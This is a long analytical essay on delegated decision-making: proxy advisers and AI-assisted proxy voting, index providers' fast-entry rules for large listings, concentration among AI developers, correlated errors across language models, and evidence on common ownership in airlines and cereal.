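Each of the 16 policies on BlackRock's menu comes from one of three proxy advisers, ISS, Glass Lewis or Egan-Jones. Two of the policies are for Catholic investors and two are for union pension plans. ISS and Glass Lewis together hold roughly 90% of the market for proxy advice, according to *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* by Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen.

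Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees fund managers, gives the agency's side of how this happened in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026). In 1988 the Labor Department wrote in a letter about the cosmetics company Avon that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them for the members' benefit. The SEC took up the idea in a 2003 rule, which led managers to vote on almost everything. Few could afford to study thousands of shareholder meetings, so they bought advice on how to vote. The SEC had also suggested in letters to the industry that managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by leaving votes to a proxy adviser. Managers came to treat the advice as legal protection even in votes where they had no conflict, and Daly admits that the agency was too slow to step in.

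Daly also accuses the firms of imposing social and political views on companies whose shares they don't own. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) offers a less sinister explanation for slanted advice. In its model, each firm writes the policy that best suits its average customer, and different firms serve customers with different preferences. BlackRock's menu of policies looks much like the market in this model.

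On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing regulators to reconsider the rules on proxy advisers and to enforce fraud law against the advisers. It also directed them to examine whether fund managers had breached their duties by following ISS and Glass Lewis on diversity and environmental matters. Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues think this instruction puts considerable pressure on managers to stop relying on the two firms. Glass Lewis plans to stop offering its standard voting guidelines in 2027 and to tailor its recommendations to each client.

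### Proxy IQ

Within weeks, JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages over $4.5 trillion, announced in a company memo that it would replace proxy advisers with its own AI system, Proxy IQ, for American votes. The system analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. According to the memo, described in ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, the business is the first major investment firm to make this change.

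People still make the decisions, at least formally. Braswell, in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, writes that Proxy IQ gives recommendations to portfolio managers, and Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues write that JPMorgan's stewardship team decides with the help of AI. None of these accounts explains how the bank tests the system or how often its staff overrule it. The overrule rate would tell us most about who is really deciding. Real supervision looks feasible. If each meeting has ten items, 3,000 meetings produce 30,000 decisions, and a team of ten could spend ten minutes on each in about three months. But most American companies hold their meetings in the spring, so the team would be tempted to accept the system's recommendations on routine items without checking them.

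Daly has said that managers may use language models and AI agents for voting, but not to replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices* adds that Daly wants training, human oversight, transparency and systems that an auditor can check. These are one official's remarks, not a rule.

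A saver's vote can now pass through an employer's retirement plan, a fund and the fund's manager to the manager's AI. Companies will try to influence the AI's decision. Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, recommend making the reasons for a proposal "easy to find and hard to misread" because AI tools may be reading them. That is sound advice for honest companies, but AI shoppers responded to reworded product descriptions even when the product hadn't changed, and an AI that reads company filings could be swayed by wording in the same way.

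### Standing instructions that favour the board

Companies have meanwhile found a way to collect votes from people who own shares directly. Only about 30% of these retail investors' shares are voted, compared with about 77% of institutions', according to *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026). Those who do vote tend to side with the executives. In September 2025 the SEC's staff told ExxonMobil in a letter that they wouldn't object to a programme in which shareholders sign up once and the company then votes their shares as its board recommends. Goldman Sachs and Tesla got similar letters in September 2026, and any company can rely on Tesla's letter if it runs its programme the same way.

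Goldman could clearly benefit from the idea. In 2025, about a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in bonuses meant to keep its two top executives, and the owners of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote. So about 50% of all shares supported the bonuses and 25% opposed them. If every absent shareholder had given a standing instruction to vote with the board, support would have risen to 75% of the votes cast and opposition would have fallen from a third to a quarter, without anyone changing their mind. In a closer contest, a few enrolments could decide the result. If three quarters of the shares vote and the board loses by 49% to 51%, the gap is only 1.5% of all shares.

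James McRitchie, an investor who often campaigns at company meetings, calls the design "blatantly one-sided". He would let shareholders give standing instructions based on their own priorities, such as limits on executive pay. On 8 October 2026 the SEC's staff answered that companies needn't offer any alternative to following the board, though a programme could, with some conditions, let people follow a third party's recommendations. Supporters reply that the programmes are voluntary and raise turnout, and Goldman's shareholders can still change their vote on any proposal or leave the programme. But someone who would leave a ballot unopened probably won't check each proposal and decide whether to override the board, and the company running the programme has no reason to remind them. Few people used such programmes in 2026, so these effects are mostly hypothetical.

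### Permission not to vote

The SEC's guidance of 2 December 2026 lets index fund managers agree with clients to vote less or not at all, and it also allows pass-through voting. A manager that doesn't want to vote has to say so in the contract, because a contract that doesn't mention voting still implies that the manager has authority to vote.

A manager that votes has to investigate enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. The SEC also asks managers to consider whether voting fits a passive client's objectives. Its chair, Paul Atkins, told lawyers the next day that managers stay responsible for their votes when they use a proxy adviser, and that they should weigh whether research on votes belongs in a low-cost index fund (EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026)). Some managers will probably be glad to stop voting,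 since they earn so little from a good vote.

Abstention would take the vote away from the manager without giving it to most savers. It would also give the company-run programmes more power, because the shares enrolled with the board would make up a larger part of the votes cast.

### Defaults and menus for AI agents

An AI agent's developer can also offer users their choices back, for example with a setting that makes the agent ask before it spends money. If users behaved like Vanguard's savers, only 230,000 out of 10 million would use it, and the rest would keep the developer's default. I expect more users would, because a saver's vote has almost no effect on the saver, while a bad hotel booking spoils the user's own holiday. Savers may be a better guide to choices that mostly affect other people, such as whether an agent favours shops that treat their staff well. A user gains little from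 making those choices, just as a saver gains little from choosing a voting policy.

Who writes the options also matters. A shopping site that lets customers tell its agent to "always buy our recommended product" would be offering the same sort of instruction that Goldman offers its shareholders. Employers who supply agents to their staff may choose the settings for them, as employers already choose voting policies for a million retirement savers.

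AI could give savers more control over how their funds vote. A saver at Vanguard can't choose to vote against every pay package above $50 million and follow the board's recommendation on everything else, because no policy on offer combines the two. BlackRock lets some institutions write their own policy, but that takes staff or a hired adviser. An AI system could apply such an instruction, written in plain words, to thousands of proposals for very little money.

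The AI would still have to guess on everything the instruction left out. In the book-trading experiment described earlier, Anthropic's agents agreed with their users on only 61% of pairs of books after a short chat, which gives some idea of how hard this is. In a vote, though, the direction of the mistakes matters more than their number. Suppose 60% of savers support a proposal, and an AI casts each saver's vote correctly 61% of the time, with mistakes equally likely on both sides. It would record 0.6 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.39, or about 52% in favour, so the proposal would still pass. Now suppose a more accurate AI gets every opponent right but wrongly votes no for a fifth of the supporters. It is right 88% of the time, yet it records only 48% in favour and the proposal fails. No saver could detect this bias from their own votes, but someone could find it quickly by asking a few thousand savers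 how they would have voted and comparing their answers with the votes the AI cast.

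## Why delegation gathers in few hands

Hardly any savers took their votes back, so most of the votes have stayed with fund managers, and three firms manage most of the index money. The economics of running a fund explain much of this concentration. AI developers face some of the same pressures, with much larger sums at stake.

### Why the biggest index funds keep growing

An index fund needs traders, software, accountants, lawyers and a licence to use the index, and most of these cost about the same for a large fund as for a small one. Suppose a fund costs $5 million a year to run, plus 0.01% of its assets (invented figures). To break even, it has to charge 0.51% if it holds $1 billion, but only 0.015% if it holds $100 billion. Active managers also spread their costs as they grow, but unlike index funds, they can put only a limited amount of money into a good idea about a small company before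 their buying pushes up the price too much.

Savers also have little reason to pick a small index fund. A new active fund can promise better choices, but a new S&P 500 fund can compete only on its fee, and some of the largest already charge about 0.03%. In 2018 Fidelity launched index funds with no fee, using its own lists of stocks to avoid paying for a licence, but the Big Three are still the largest.

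Heavily traded ETFs tend to attract more traders. Anyone who buys and later sells an ETF loses the gap between the buying and selling prices, and that gap is usually narrowest for the most heavily traded funds. State Street's SPY, the oldest US ETF, has long charged about 0.09% a year, three times as much as rivals that track the same index. For someone who holds it for a week, the extra fee comes to about 0.001%, so a slightly narrower gap more than makes up for it. Long-term savers are better off in the cheaper funds, and many have moved to them.

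### The Problem of Twelve

John Coates, a Harvard law professor, argued in *The Problem of Twelve* (2018) that if indexing kept growing, about twelve people would soon have practical power over most US public companies. Twelve is an illustrative figure for the few people at the largest index managers who decide how to vote, along with others who influence them.

In a 2019 paper, Bebchuk and Hirst projected from past growth that the Big Three's share of the votes at S&P 500 companies would rise from about 25% in 2017 to 34% within a decade and 41% within two. If the three managers voted alike, a 41% share would let them decide any contest in which other shareholders' support was between about 15% and 85%, compared with a third to two thirds at 25%.

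The Big Three seem to have fallen behind this projection. On a straight line from 25% to 34%, they would have had about 32% of the votes in 2025. But recent estimates put their stake at around 20% of the average company, or 15–16% of the whole index, which is no higher than the 20.5% Bebchuk and Hirst found for 2017. If other shareholders still vote at the same rate, a 20% stake gives the three about 24% of the votes. The newer estimates are rougher and use different methods, so they don't prove that growth has stopped. It may have slowed because competitors such as Fidelity and Schwab take some of the new index money, and because the largest companies, in which index funds hold smaller stakes, have become a bigger part of the market.

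### People write the indexes

The firms that write the lists are also few, though for a different reason. Pension funds name a particular index in their managers' contracts, and traders use futures and options linked to it, so a better list from an unknown firm would struggle to attract users. A saver can easily swap one S&P 500 fund for another, but the same committee chooses the stocks for both.

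In *Passive in Name Only* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), law professor Adriana Robertson points out that "indices do not fall from the sky" but result from people's decisions, which scholars had largely overlooked. The S&P 500 is the clearest case. Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO* describes its unnamed committee, which mostly follows published rules but keeps some discretion. Those rules kept out the carmaker Tesla for ten years, until it met the profit test in 2020. Elm Wealth's *Mega-IPOs and Index Fund Mechanics* (2026) calculates that including Tesla from the start would have added about 0.3% a year to savers' index returns. Tesla would have started at about 0.015% of the index, and its shares then rose 230-fold.

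Johannes Petry, Jan Fichtner and Eelke Heemskerk argue in *Steering Capital* (2021) that index providers have a kind of private authority, because companies and governments change their behaviour to be included in an index. MSCI refused three times to add mainland Chinese shares to its emerging-markets index, then agreed in 2017 after China made it easier for foreigners to trade them. The same year, Snapchat's parent company sold shares that carried no votes. S&P Dow Jones responded by barring new companies with several classes of shares from the S&P 500, and FTSE Russell began requiring public shareholders to hold at least 5% of the votes. S&P dropped its ban in 2023. Each of these decisions changed how other people's savings were invested, and few of those savers would have known.

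### New rules for very large listings

In 2026, index providers had to decide how soon to admit some of the largest companies ever to go public. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, wanted to join the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. According to RTÉ's *SpaceX mulls Nasdaq listing after seeking early index entry, sources say*, two people familiar with the plans said SpaceX would list on the exchange only if it got into the index early.

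In February, Nasdaq had already begun consulting on a rule change. Its old rules made new companies wait at least three months to join the index and required at least 10% of a company's shares to be available for public trading (the float). The new rules in Nasdaq (2026) took effect on 1 May and set no minimum float. They offer "Fast Entry" to a company that would rank among the index's 40 largest members on its seventh trading day, and the company normally joins after its fifteenth.

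FTSE Russell and S&P Dow Jones also held consultations. FTSE Russell (2026) relaxed its rules on 26 May, arguing that its indexes should reflect big changes in the market promptly. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) refused on 4 June to relax the rules for the S&P 500, saying that size alone doesn't justify an exception. It did relax them for its total-market indexes, which are meant to cover nearly the whole market.

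| Index | Wait after listing | Minimum float | Other main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | None | Would rank in the top 40 |
| Russell US indexes | 5 trading days | 5%, or less if insiders' shares will bring it to 5% within a year | Tradable shares worth more than a set cutoff |
| S&P 500 | 12 months | 10% | Profit in the latest quarter and over the latest four together |
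| S&P Total Market Index | Fast track with five business days' notice | 10%, or tradable shares worth at least a tenth of the 100th-largest company | None for profit |

*If S&P Dow Jones rewrites its listing rules* (Roytburg, 2026) explains the purpose of each of the old requirements. The wait gives the price time to settle, the minimum float ensures there are enough shares for funds to buy, and the profit test is meant to screen for quality. SpaceX also failed the profit test, since it lost $4.94 billion in 2025 (BNN Bloomberg, *SpaceX denied fast index entry by S&P 500*, 2026).

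SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June and joined the Nasdaq-100 less than a month later. Anthropic listed on 19 November and, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), will join the index on 21 December. It had to wait slightly longer than SpaceX because it listed shortly before the index providers' regular December reviews, as Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) explains.

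### Who has to buy, and how much

Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, has said that funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 own about 3% to 4% of the companies in it. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) quotes this from an article in The Information.

Most indexes count only the value of a company's tradable shares, but Nasdaq counts up to three times that value when only a small part of the company is tradable. SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares, about 4% of the company, so Nasdaq would count it at about $225 billion. To own 3% to 4% of that, the funds needed to buy $6.8 billion to $9 billion of shares, or 9% to 12% of all the shares SpaceX had sold. The Information expected them to buy $8.5 billion.

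The same calculation works for Anthropic. It sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, and by 3 December the price had risen to $121, making those shares worth about $118 billion. Index funds would need to buy $11 billion to $14 billion of them. JPMorgan's estimate is more than $12 billion, according to Parekh, though Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) gives half that. Funds that follow other indexes have to buy too. Before the listing, the bank Berenberg expected all of them together to buy more than $19 billion in the first month.

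Nasdaq defended the tripling as cautious because its old rule counted any company with a float above 10% at its full listed value. A company with a 12% float used to count at 100% and now counts at 36%. The defense is fair for such companies, but a company with a 4% float, like SpaceX, couldn't join the index before and now counts at 12%.

### The case against fast entry, and for it

Owen Lamont, who works for an active manager, thinks 15 days is too short to find out what a company is worth. His main example in *Special treatment for the SpaceX IPO?* is VinFast, a Vietnamese carmaker that listed in 2023 with a float of about 1%. Its shares rose about 700%, briefly valuing it at nearly $200 billion. Anyone who bought on the fifteenth day paid $17.21 for shares that later fell to around $3. The banks that sell a newly listed company's shares also often trade to support the price during the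 first month, so index funds may be buying at a price that won't last.

The best evidence comes from CRSP, an index provider that already adds some new companies to its indexes after five days. More than $3 trillion in Vanguard funds tracks those indexes. Lamont cites a 2026 paper by Chris Murray and Marco Sammon, which found that these companies' share prices rise before they join and then fall by as much as 10% over the following months. Companies that join this quickly also raise 6% more from their listings, so some of what index investors lose goes to the companies. With a longer wait, traders can build up shares gradually and then sell them to the index funds.

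Elm Wealth, an investment firm, thinks savers have little to worry about. Even if new listings raised $280 billion over a year or two, the shares sold would make up only 0.4% of the US market. If those shares then lost half their value, a fund that holds the whole market would lose 0.2%. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 could lose more because of how the index weights companies, but the loss would still be modest. If they put $12 billion of their $800 billion into Anthropic and its shares lost half their value, the funds would lose 0.75%.

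Waiting can also be costly, as it was with Tesla. Yingjin Gan and Francisco Ibanez, in Chief Investment Officer's *Closing the Representation Gap*, describe the choice as a trade-off between representing the market and avoiding too much trading. Since more than 80% of new companies are worth under $2 billion, Gan and Ibanez would fast-track only the few large enough to matter.

So the sums at stake for any one saver are small, but the way Nasdaq came to change the rule is more troubling. Nasdaq earns money when companies list on its exchange, and it can offer them a place in an index that other people's savings must follow. It also earns fees from the funds, and its revenue from licensing indexes has risen 80% since 2021. Michael Green, a strategist at an ETF firm, told The Information that people at Nasdaq are "forced under competitive pressure to do the wrong thing". Friedman replies that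 the index business made its decision independently of the exchange. FTSE Russell had no American listing to win but also relaxed its rules, so competition for listings can't be the whole explanation.

Savers had a chance to object. Asset managers mostly supported the change when Nasdaq (2026) consulted them, while several individual investors sent nearly identical letters against it. One of these, the SEC's *Letter Type B*, calls the changes "a fundamental departure from the index's role as a replicable benchmark". Nasdaq reduced its planned multiplier from five to three but kept the 15 days. Friedman notes that investors can switch to another index, though taxes and limited workplace plans make that hard for some. All investors could at least read the new rules before the funds bought anything.

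### Fixed costs in AI

A leading AI model costs a great deal to train and comparatively little to serve to one more user. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of training the most expensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost rises tenfold in under three years. A developer that spends $1 billion on training has to recover $100 from each user if it has 10 million users, but only $10 from each if it has 100 million.

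Index funds have fixed costs too, but a manager that spent ten times as much wouldn't track the index any better. An AI developer can make a better model by spending more. The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why this kind of spending keeps the number of firms low even as a market grows. Suppose customers spend $10 billion a year and each developer must spend $2 billion a year to stay competitive, so the market can support five developers. If customers' spending doubles, the market can support ten developers at the same cost, but still only five if each doubles its own spending to keep up with the others.

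Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, contrasts AI with the computers of the 1970s, which became small enough for people to own. AI systems are instead getting bigger and moving into larger data centres, and the few organisations that can pay for them may capture most of the value. The essay argues that this isn't inevitable, because legislators and institutions can choose to spread access more widely, even if doing so is somewhat less efficient.

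Use of AI is already concentrated. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which is an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on language model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Consumers instead favored ChatGPT, which received about two thirds of visits to AI chatbot sites in early 2026, according to the analytics firm Similarweb. Google's Gemini received about a fifth. These figures are already old for such a fast-changing market, and they measure all use of AI, most of which isn't delegation.

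The leaders also change places much faster than index managers do. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI had half of companies' spending in 2023 and Anthropic had 12%. A business can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, and has a reason to when a better one appears. An S&P 500 fund never becomes much better than its rivals, so savers rarely have a reason to switch.

Cheaper models push against concentration too. Reaching last year's best performance costs far less than reaching this year's. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Menlo estimated that these open-weight models accounted for 11% of companies' use in 2025, down from 19% the year before. OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between hundreds of models, found that they handled about a third of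 its traffic. OpenRouter's customers like to shop around, so Menlo's figure is probably closer to most companies' use. But even rarely used open models can limit what the leading developers charge, just as a cheap, little-known fund can limit fees.

### Who sets an agent's defaults

Counting developers can overstate how many separate decision-makers there are. Many companies sell their own branded agents that run on someone else's model, much as hundreds of funds follow one provider's indexes. The developer's training determines how the model behaves when it has no instructions. The company selling the agent then adds instructions, and an employer may add more. The user usually comes last and can change only what the others have left open.

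Whoever controls a phone or browser can also choose which agent people see first. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 for a similar position, as the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to court documents in the US government's antitrust case, although anyone can change that setting in seconds. More than 97% of the eligible money at Vanguard stayed under the funds' own voting policies, so an agent's maker could gain a lot of influence by setting the defaults, even if users were free to change them.

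### When a more accurate tool makes hiring worse

If many people use the same agent, or different agents built on one model, their choices become correlated, which means that they tend to be right or wrong together. Independent mistakes largely cancel out in a large group. If n judgements each have a correlation of ρ with the others, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

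independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand agents are worth only a little more than three independent ones.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing a tool can do harm even if the tool is more accurate than what it replaces. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey. In their model, companies take turns hiring from the same pool of applicants, and each picks the best remaining person on its list.

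Suppose two companies each want to hire one of three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary (the figures here are invented). Each company's own recruiters rank the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. A screening tool does better, ranking her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A coin toss decides which company hires first.

If both companies use the tool, they have the same list. The first hires the top applicant and the second hires the next, so the excellent applicant gets a job unless she is ranked last. That gives her an 80% chance. If both use their own recruiters, the first company hires her 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second company chooses between the remaining two applicants using its own recruiters' ranking. It hires her if they ranked her first, or if they ranked her second and the first company has taken the person above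 her, which together happens 65% of the time. Her chance of being hired is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 82.5%.

| Who screens the applicants | First company's chance of hiring her | Second company's chance | Chance that either hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 41.25% | 41.25% | 82.5% |
| First uses the tool, second its recruiters | 47.5% | 38% | 85.5% |
| Both use the tool | 40% | 40% | 80% |

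The columns are for two named companies, either of which may win the coin toss. Each company does better with the tool, whether the other uses it (40% against 38%) or not (47.5% against 41.25%). Yet when both use it, each does worse than if neither had (40% against 41.25%). The combined result is best when only one company uses the tool, because its accuracy helps and a second opinion can still catch its mistakes.

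This doesn't happen if the tool is accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), model a market with many employers and applicants, and find that a shared tool usually leads employers to hire worse applicants but gives more applicants the job they want most. An applicant whom several employers accept can choose between them, but one whom the shared tool underrates is likely to be turned down everywhere.

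### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several developers' models would restore second opinions only if the models err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

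Models from the same company or with a similar design agreed more often. But the larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies, had highly correlated errors. In a résumé-screening task, the researchers found effects on hiring like those the theory predicts. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. It used a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree often anyway.

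Some of this agreement may come from the tests. If an answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of the errors as models improve. Some questions also have a wrong answer that misleads people as well as models. But neither problem would explain why models from the same company agree more than others do.

Many tasks people give to agents have no right answer, and models look even more alike on those tasks. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver. People might well say "river" too, so the experiment doesn't show that models are less varied than people. But it does mean that someone who asks a second model for a fresh idea will often get the first model's idea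 again.

### Why index funds can act alike with less harm

Index funds behave more uniformly than any group of AI models. All funds that track the Nasdaq-100 will need Anthropic's shares around 21 December, whatever the price. But other investors have known the date for weeks and can prepare to sell. Parekh notes that employees and early investors can sell up to 303 million shares from 15 December. JPMorgan estimates that the index funds will need about 100 million. Investors who think the price is too high can profit by selling to them.

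This works less well when there are few shares to sell or little time to prepare, which is why Lamont wants the largest companies to wait longer. It hardly works at all for AI agents, because nobody publishes what they will choose. Allouah and colleagues found that an update switched Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference from the bottom row of products to the top. Everyone who shopped with that model would have switched at the same moment, and sellers would have found out from their sales.

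Prices can still limit some of the damage. If millions of agents choose the same hotel, it fills up or raises its rates, and the agents have to look elsewhere. An employer can also profit by hiring good people whom everyone else's tool has missed, as an active investor does by buying neglected shares, but only if its own judgement is good enough. In the hiring example, a company that goes back to its recruiters while the other keeps the tool lowers its chance of hiring the excellent applicant from 40% to 38%, so neither goes back. If the recruiters ranked her first 55% of the time and second 25%, the chance would rise to 41%, and one of the two companies would keep using its recruiters. But if recruiters lose their skill because companies have stopped asking them to screen applicants, no company will gain by going back to them.

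## When one agent acts for rivals

Two companies that screen applicants with the same tool still compete, but they may compete less if they have the same owners or if the same software sets their prices. Index funds create common ownership, in which the same investors hold large stakes in competing companies, because a fund that tracks the S&P 500 buys every airline and every bank in the index. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) points out that seven shareholders held almost half of American Airlines in late 2016, and all seven were also among the ten largest shareholders of Southwest. Index managers weren't the only common owners, since Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had just bought large stakes in the four biggest US airlines.

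### A company that cares about its rival's profit

Suppose an airline could earn an extra $6 million a year by cutting its fares, but the cut would lose a rival $8 million. Someone who owns shares only in the first airline would want the cut, but someone who owns an equal fraction of both wouldn't, because the two airlines together would earn $2 million less. According to the common ownership hypothesis, managers whose main shareholders own shares in both airlines will tend to leave fares where they are.

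Economists express this as the weight, κ (kappa), that a company puts on a dollar of its rival's profit:

κ = Σγβ′ / Σγβ

For each investor, β is the fraction of the company they own, β′ is the fraction of the rival they own, and γ is their share of control over the company, which researchers usually set equal to their share of the votes. Σ means the sum over all investors. The company maximises its own profit plus κ times its rival's. It ignores the rival if κ is 0, while at κ = 1 the two companies set prices as if they were branches of a single firm. The airline in the example cuts its fares only if 6 is more than 8 × κ, which means κ must be below 0.75.

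Now suppose three index funds each own 7% of both airlines, and millions of small investors own the rest. Each fund adds 0.07 × 0.07 to the top of the formula and the same to the bottom, so both come to 0.0147 and κ is 1. The small investors own 79% of the company, but they add almost nothing to either total because the formula multiplies each tiny holding by an equally tiny share of control. κ would still be 1 if the funds owned only 0.7% each, as long as everyone else's holdings were far smaller.

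If someone then buys 20% of the first airline and none of the second, that adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the bottom of the formula and nothing to the top. The first airline's κ falls to 0.0147/0.0547, or about 0.27, and the airline cuts its fares. The second airline has no such investor, so its κ is still 1.

The hypothesis worries people because a few funds with modest stakes could in theory turn an industry into something like a monopoly. The example also shows the model's weak point. The funds own the same 21% in both cases, yet the airline goes from treating its rival as a partner to competing hard against it, depending on whether anyone else owns a large block. And if the funds held 10% of the rival instead of 7%, κ would be 1.43, so the first airline's managers should be willing to lose a dollar whenever the rival gained more than 70 cents.

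Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2019), in *Common Ownership in America*, calculated κ for pairs of S&P 500 companies from 1980 to 2017. It rose over the period, mostly because investors in general had become more diversified. BlackRock and Vanguard were only the latest part of that trend. Differences in κ between companies depended especially on how many of their shares small investors held, as the example would suggest. If companies had followed the formula, their markups (the gap between price and cost) would have risen enormously, and by 2017 more than a tenth of the S&P 500 would have been shifting wealth to other companies. *Common Ownership in America* calls these predictions "unrealistically strong" and attributes them to gaps in economists' understanding of how shareholders influence managers.

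### The dispute over airline fares

Airlines are a good test of the hypothesis because each route is a small market with public data on fares. Azar and colleagues used a 10% sample of US tickets from 2001 to 2014. They based their measure of competition on the standard index of concentration, which is the sum of the squared market shares on a route. A route split evenly between two airlines scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. To account for common ownership, they added the product of the two airlines' shares times κ, once in each direction. If κ is 1 in both directions, this adds 5,000, so the route counts as a monopoly. If κ is 0.27 in one direction and 1 in the other, it adds 3,175.

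American merger guidelines at the time presumed a merger was harmful if it added more than 200 points to the index of market concentration in an already concentrated market. By late 2014, common ownership added about 2,000 points on the average airline route, weighted by passengers.

When common ownership of the airlines on a route rose, fares on that route tended to rise. Azar and colleagues estimate that fares were 3–7% higher than they would have been under separate owners, or roughly $6 to $14 of the average $219 fare. Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose, so a surge in demand that investors had foreseen can't easily explain the higher fares.

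One test in "Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" uses BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. The purchase combined the two firms' airline shares under one owner, but those shares were such a small part of both portfolios that they almost certainly weren't the reason for the deal. The test implies that common ownership raised fares by 10–12% in total, and that the purchase itself raised them by about half a percent, or a dollar a ticket.

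Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi argue in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022) that the correlation between common ownership and fares is probably spurious. The measure of common ownership also depends on market shares, which can move with fares for reasons unrelated to who owns the airlines. The measure still rose and fell with fares when they combined real market shares with made-up ownership, but not when they combined real ownership with market shares frozen at their level in one quarter.

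Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"*, reply that the second test didn't hold market shares fixed, because airlines start and stop flying routes. Suppose three airlines each have a third of a route, and each puts a weight of 0.5 on each rival's profit. There are six pairings, counting both directions, so the measure of common ownership is 6 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.33. If one airline leaves, Dennis and colleagues set its share to zero but keep the others at a third, which gives 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.11. With the correct shares of a half each, it would be 0.25. Fares usually rise when an airline leaves a route, so a measure that falls too far then can hide a real effect of ownership.

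Azar and colleagues then built a version that follows only the airlines present in two successive quarters. This version is almost uncorrelated with market shares, but it does predict fares. They conclude that their original estimates were too low.

The reply looks right about the frozen market shares, but Dennis and colleagues had other objections. In half of the quarters studied, at least one major airline was bankrupt, and shareholders of a bankrupt company have little say in it. The link with fares weakened greatly once Dennis and colleagues allowed for this. But Azar and colleagues had already tried dropping all the quarters with a major bankruptcy, and got similar results.

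Dennis and colleagues also found no significant link when they assumed that investors control companies by threatening to sell their shares rather than by voting. Index funds can't make that threat, so votes are probably the better measure of their control.

Even if common ownership did raise fares, index funds may not have been responsible. When economists split the airline data by type of owner, common ownership by the Big Three had a slightly negative overall effect on fares, which was not always statistically significant, while common ownership by other large investors was associated with higher fares.

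### Breakfast cereal

Four companies have roughly 85% of the American cereal market, according to the public radio station KAZU (2021). Another station, GPB, reports that the Big Three each own around 5% of all four companies. *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) uses this market to compare two theories of how companies set prices.

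Their method avoids the concentration index. Each theory implies a markup for every box of cereal, and subtracting that markup from the price gives the cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a box sells for $4. If its maker cares only about its own profit, the markup might be $1.20 and the cost $2.80. If it also cares about its rivals' profits, the markup might be $1.80 and the cost $2.20. Researchers can't observe the true cost, but they know some things that shouldn't affect it. If the costs implied by a theory change with those things, the theory is probably wrong.

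Backus and colleagues found that common ownership would have raised prices a lot if companies had acted on it, but that the data better fit each company maximising its own profit. This is good evidence against the strict version of the hypothesis in one industry, but it doesn't refute the airline results, since shareholders might have more influence in some industries than in others.

### How owners could reach the person who sets the price

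A fund manager can affect prices only through the people who set them. To raise airfares, an index fund manager would have to influence an airline's board, which would have to influence the chief executive, who would have to influence the pricing department. Fund managers earn little from improving a company, and they could be taken to court for telling airlines not to compete.

In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023), Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz propose that common ownership weakens competition through executive pay. In their account, nobody has to tell managers anything about prices. An investor who owns only one company wants its executives' pay to depend heavily on its performance, so that they work hard to cut costs and take customers from rivals. An investor who also owns the rivals has less reason to insist on such pay.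 Antón and colleagues find that top managers' rewards do depend less on performance at companies with more common ownership.

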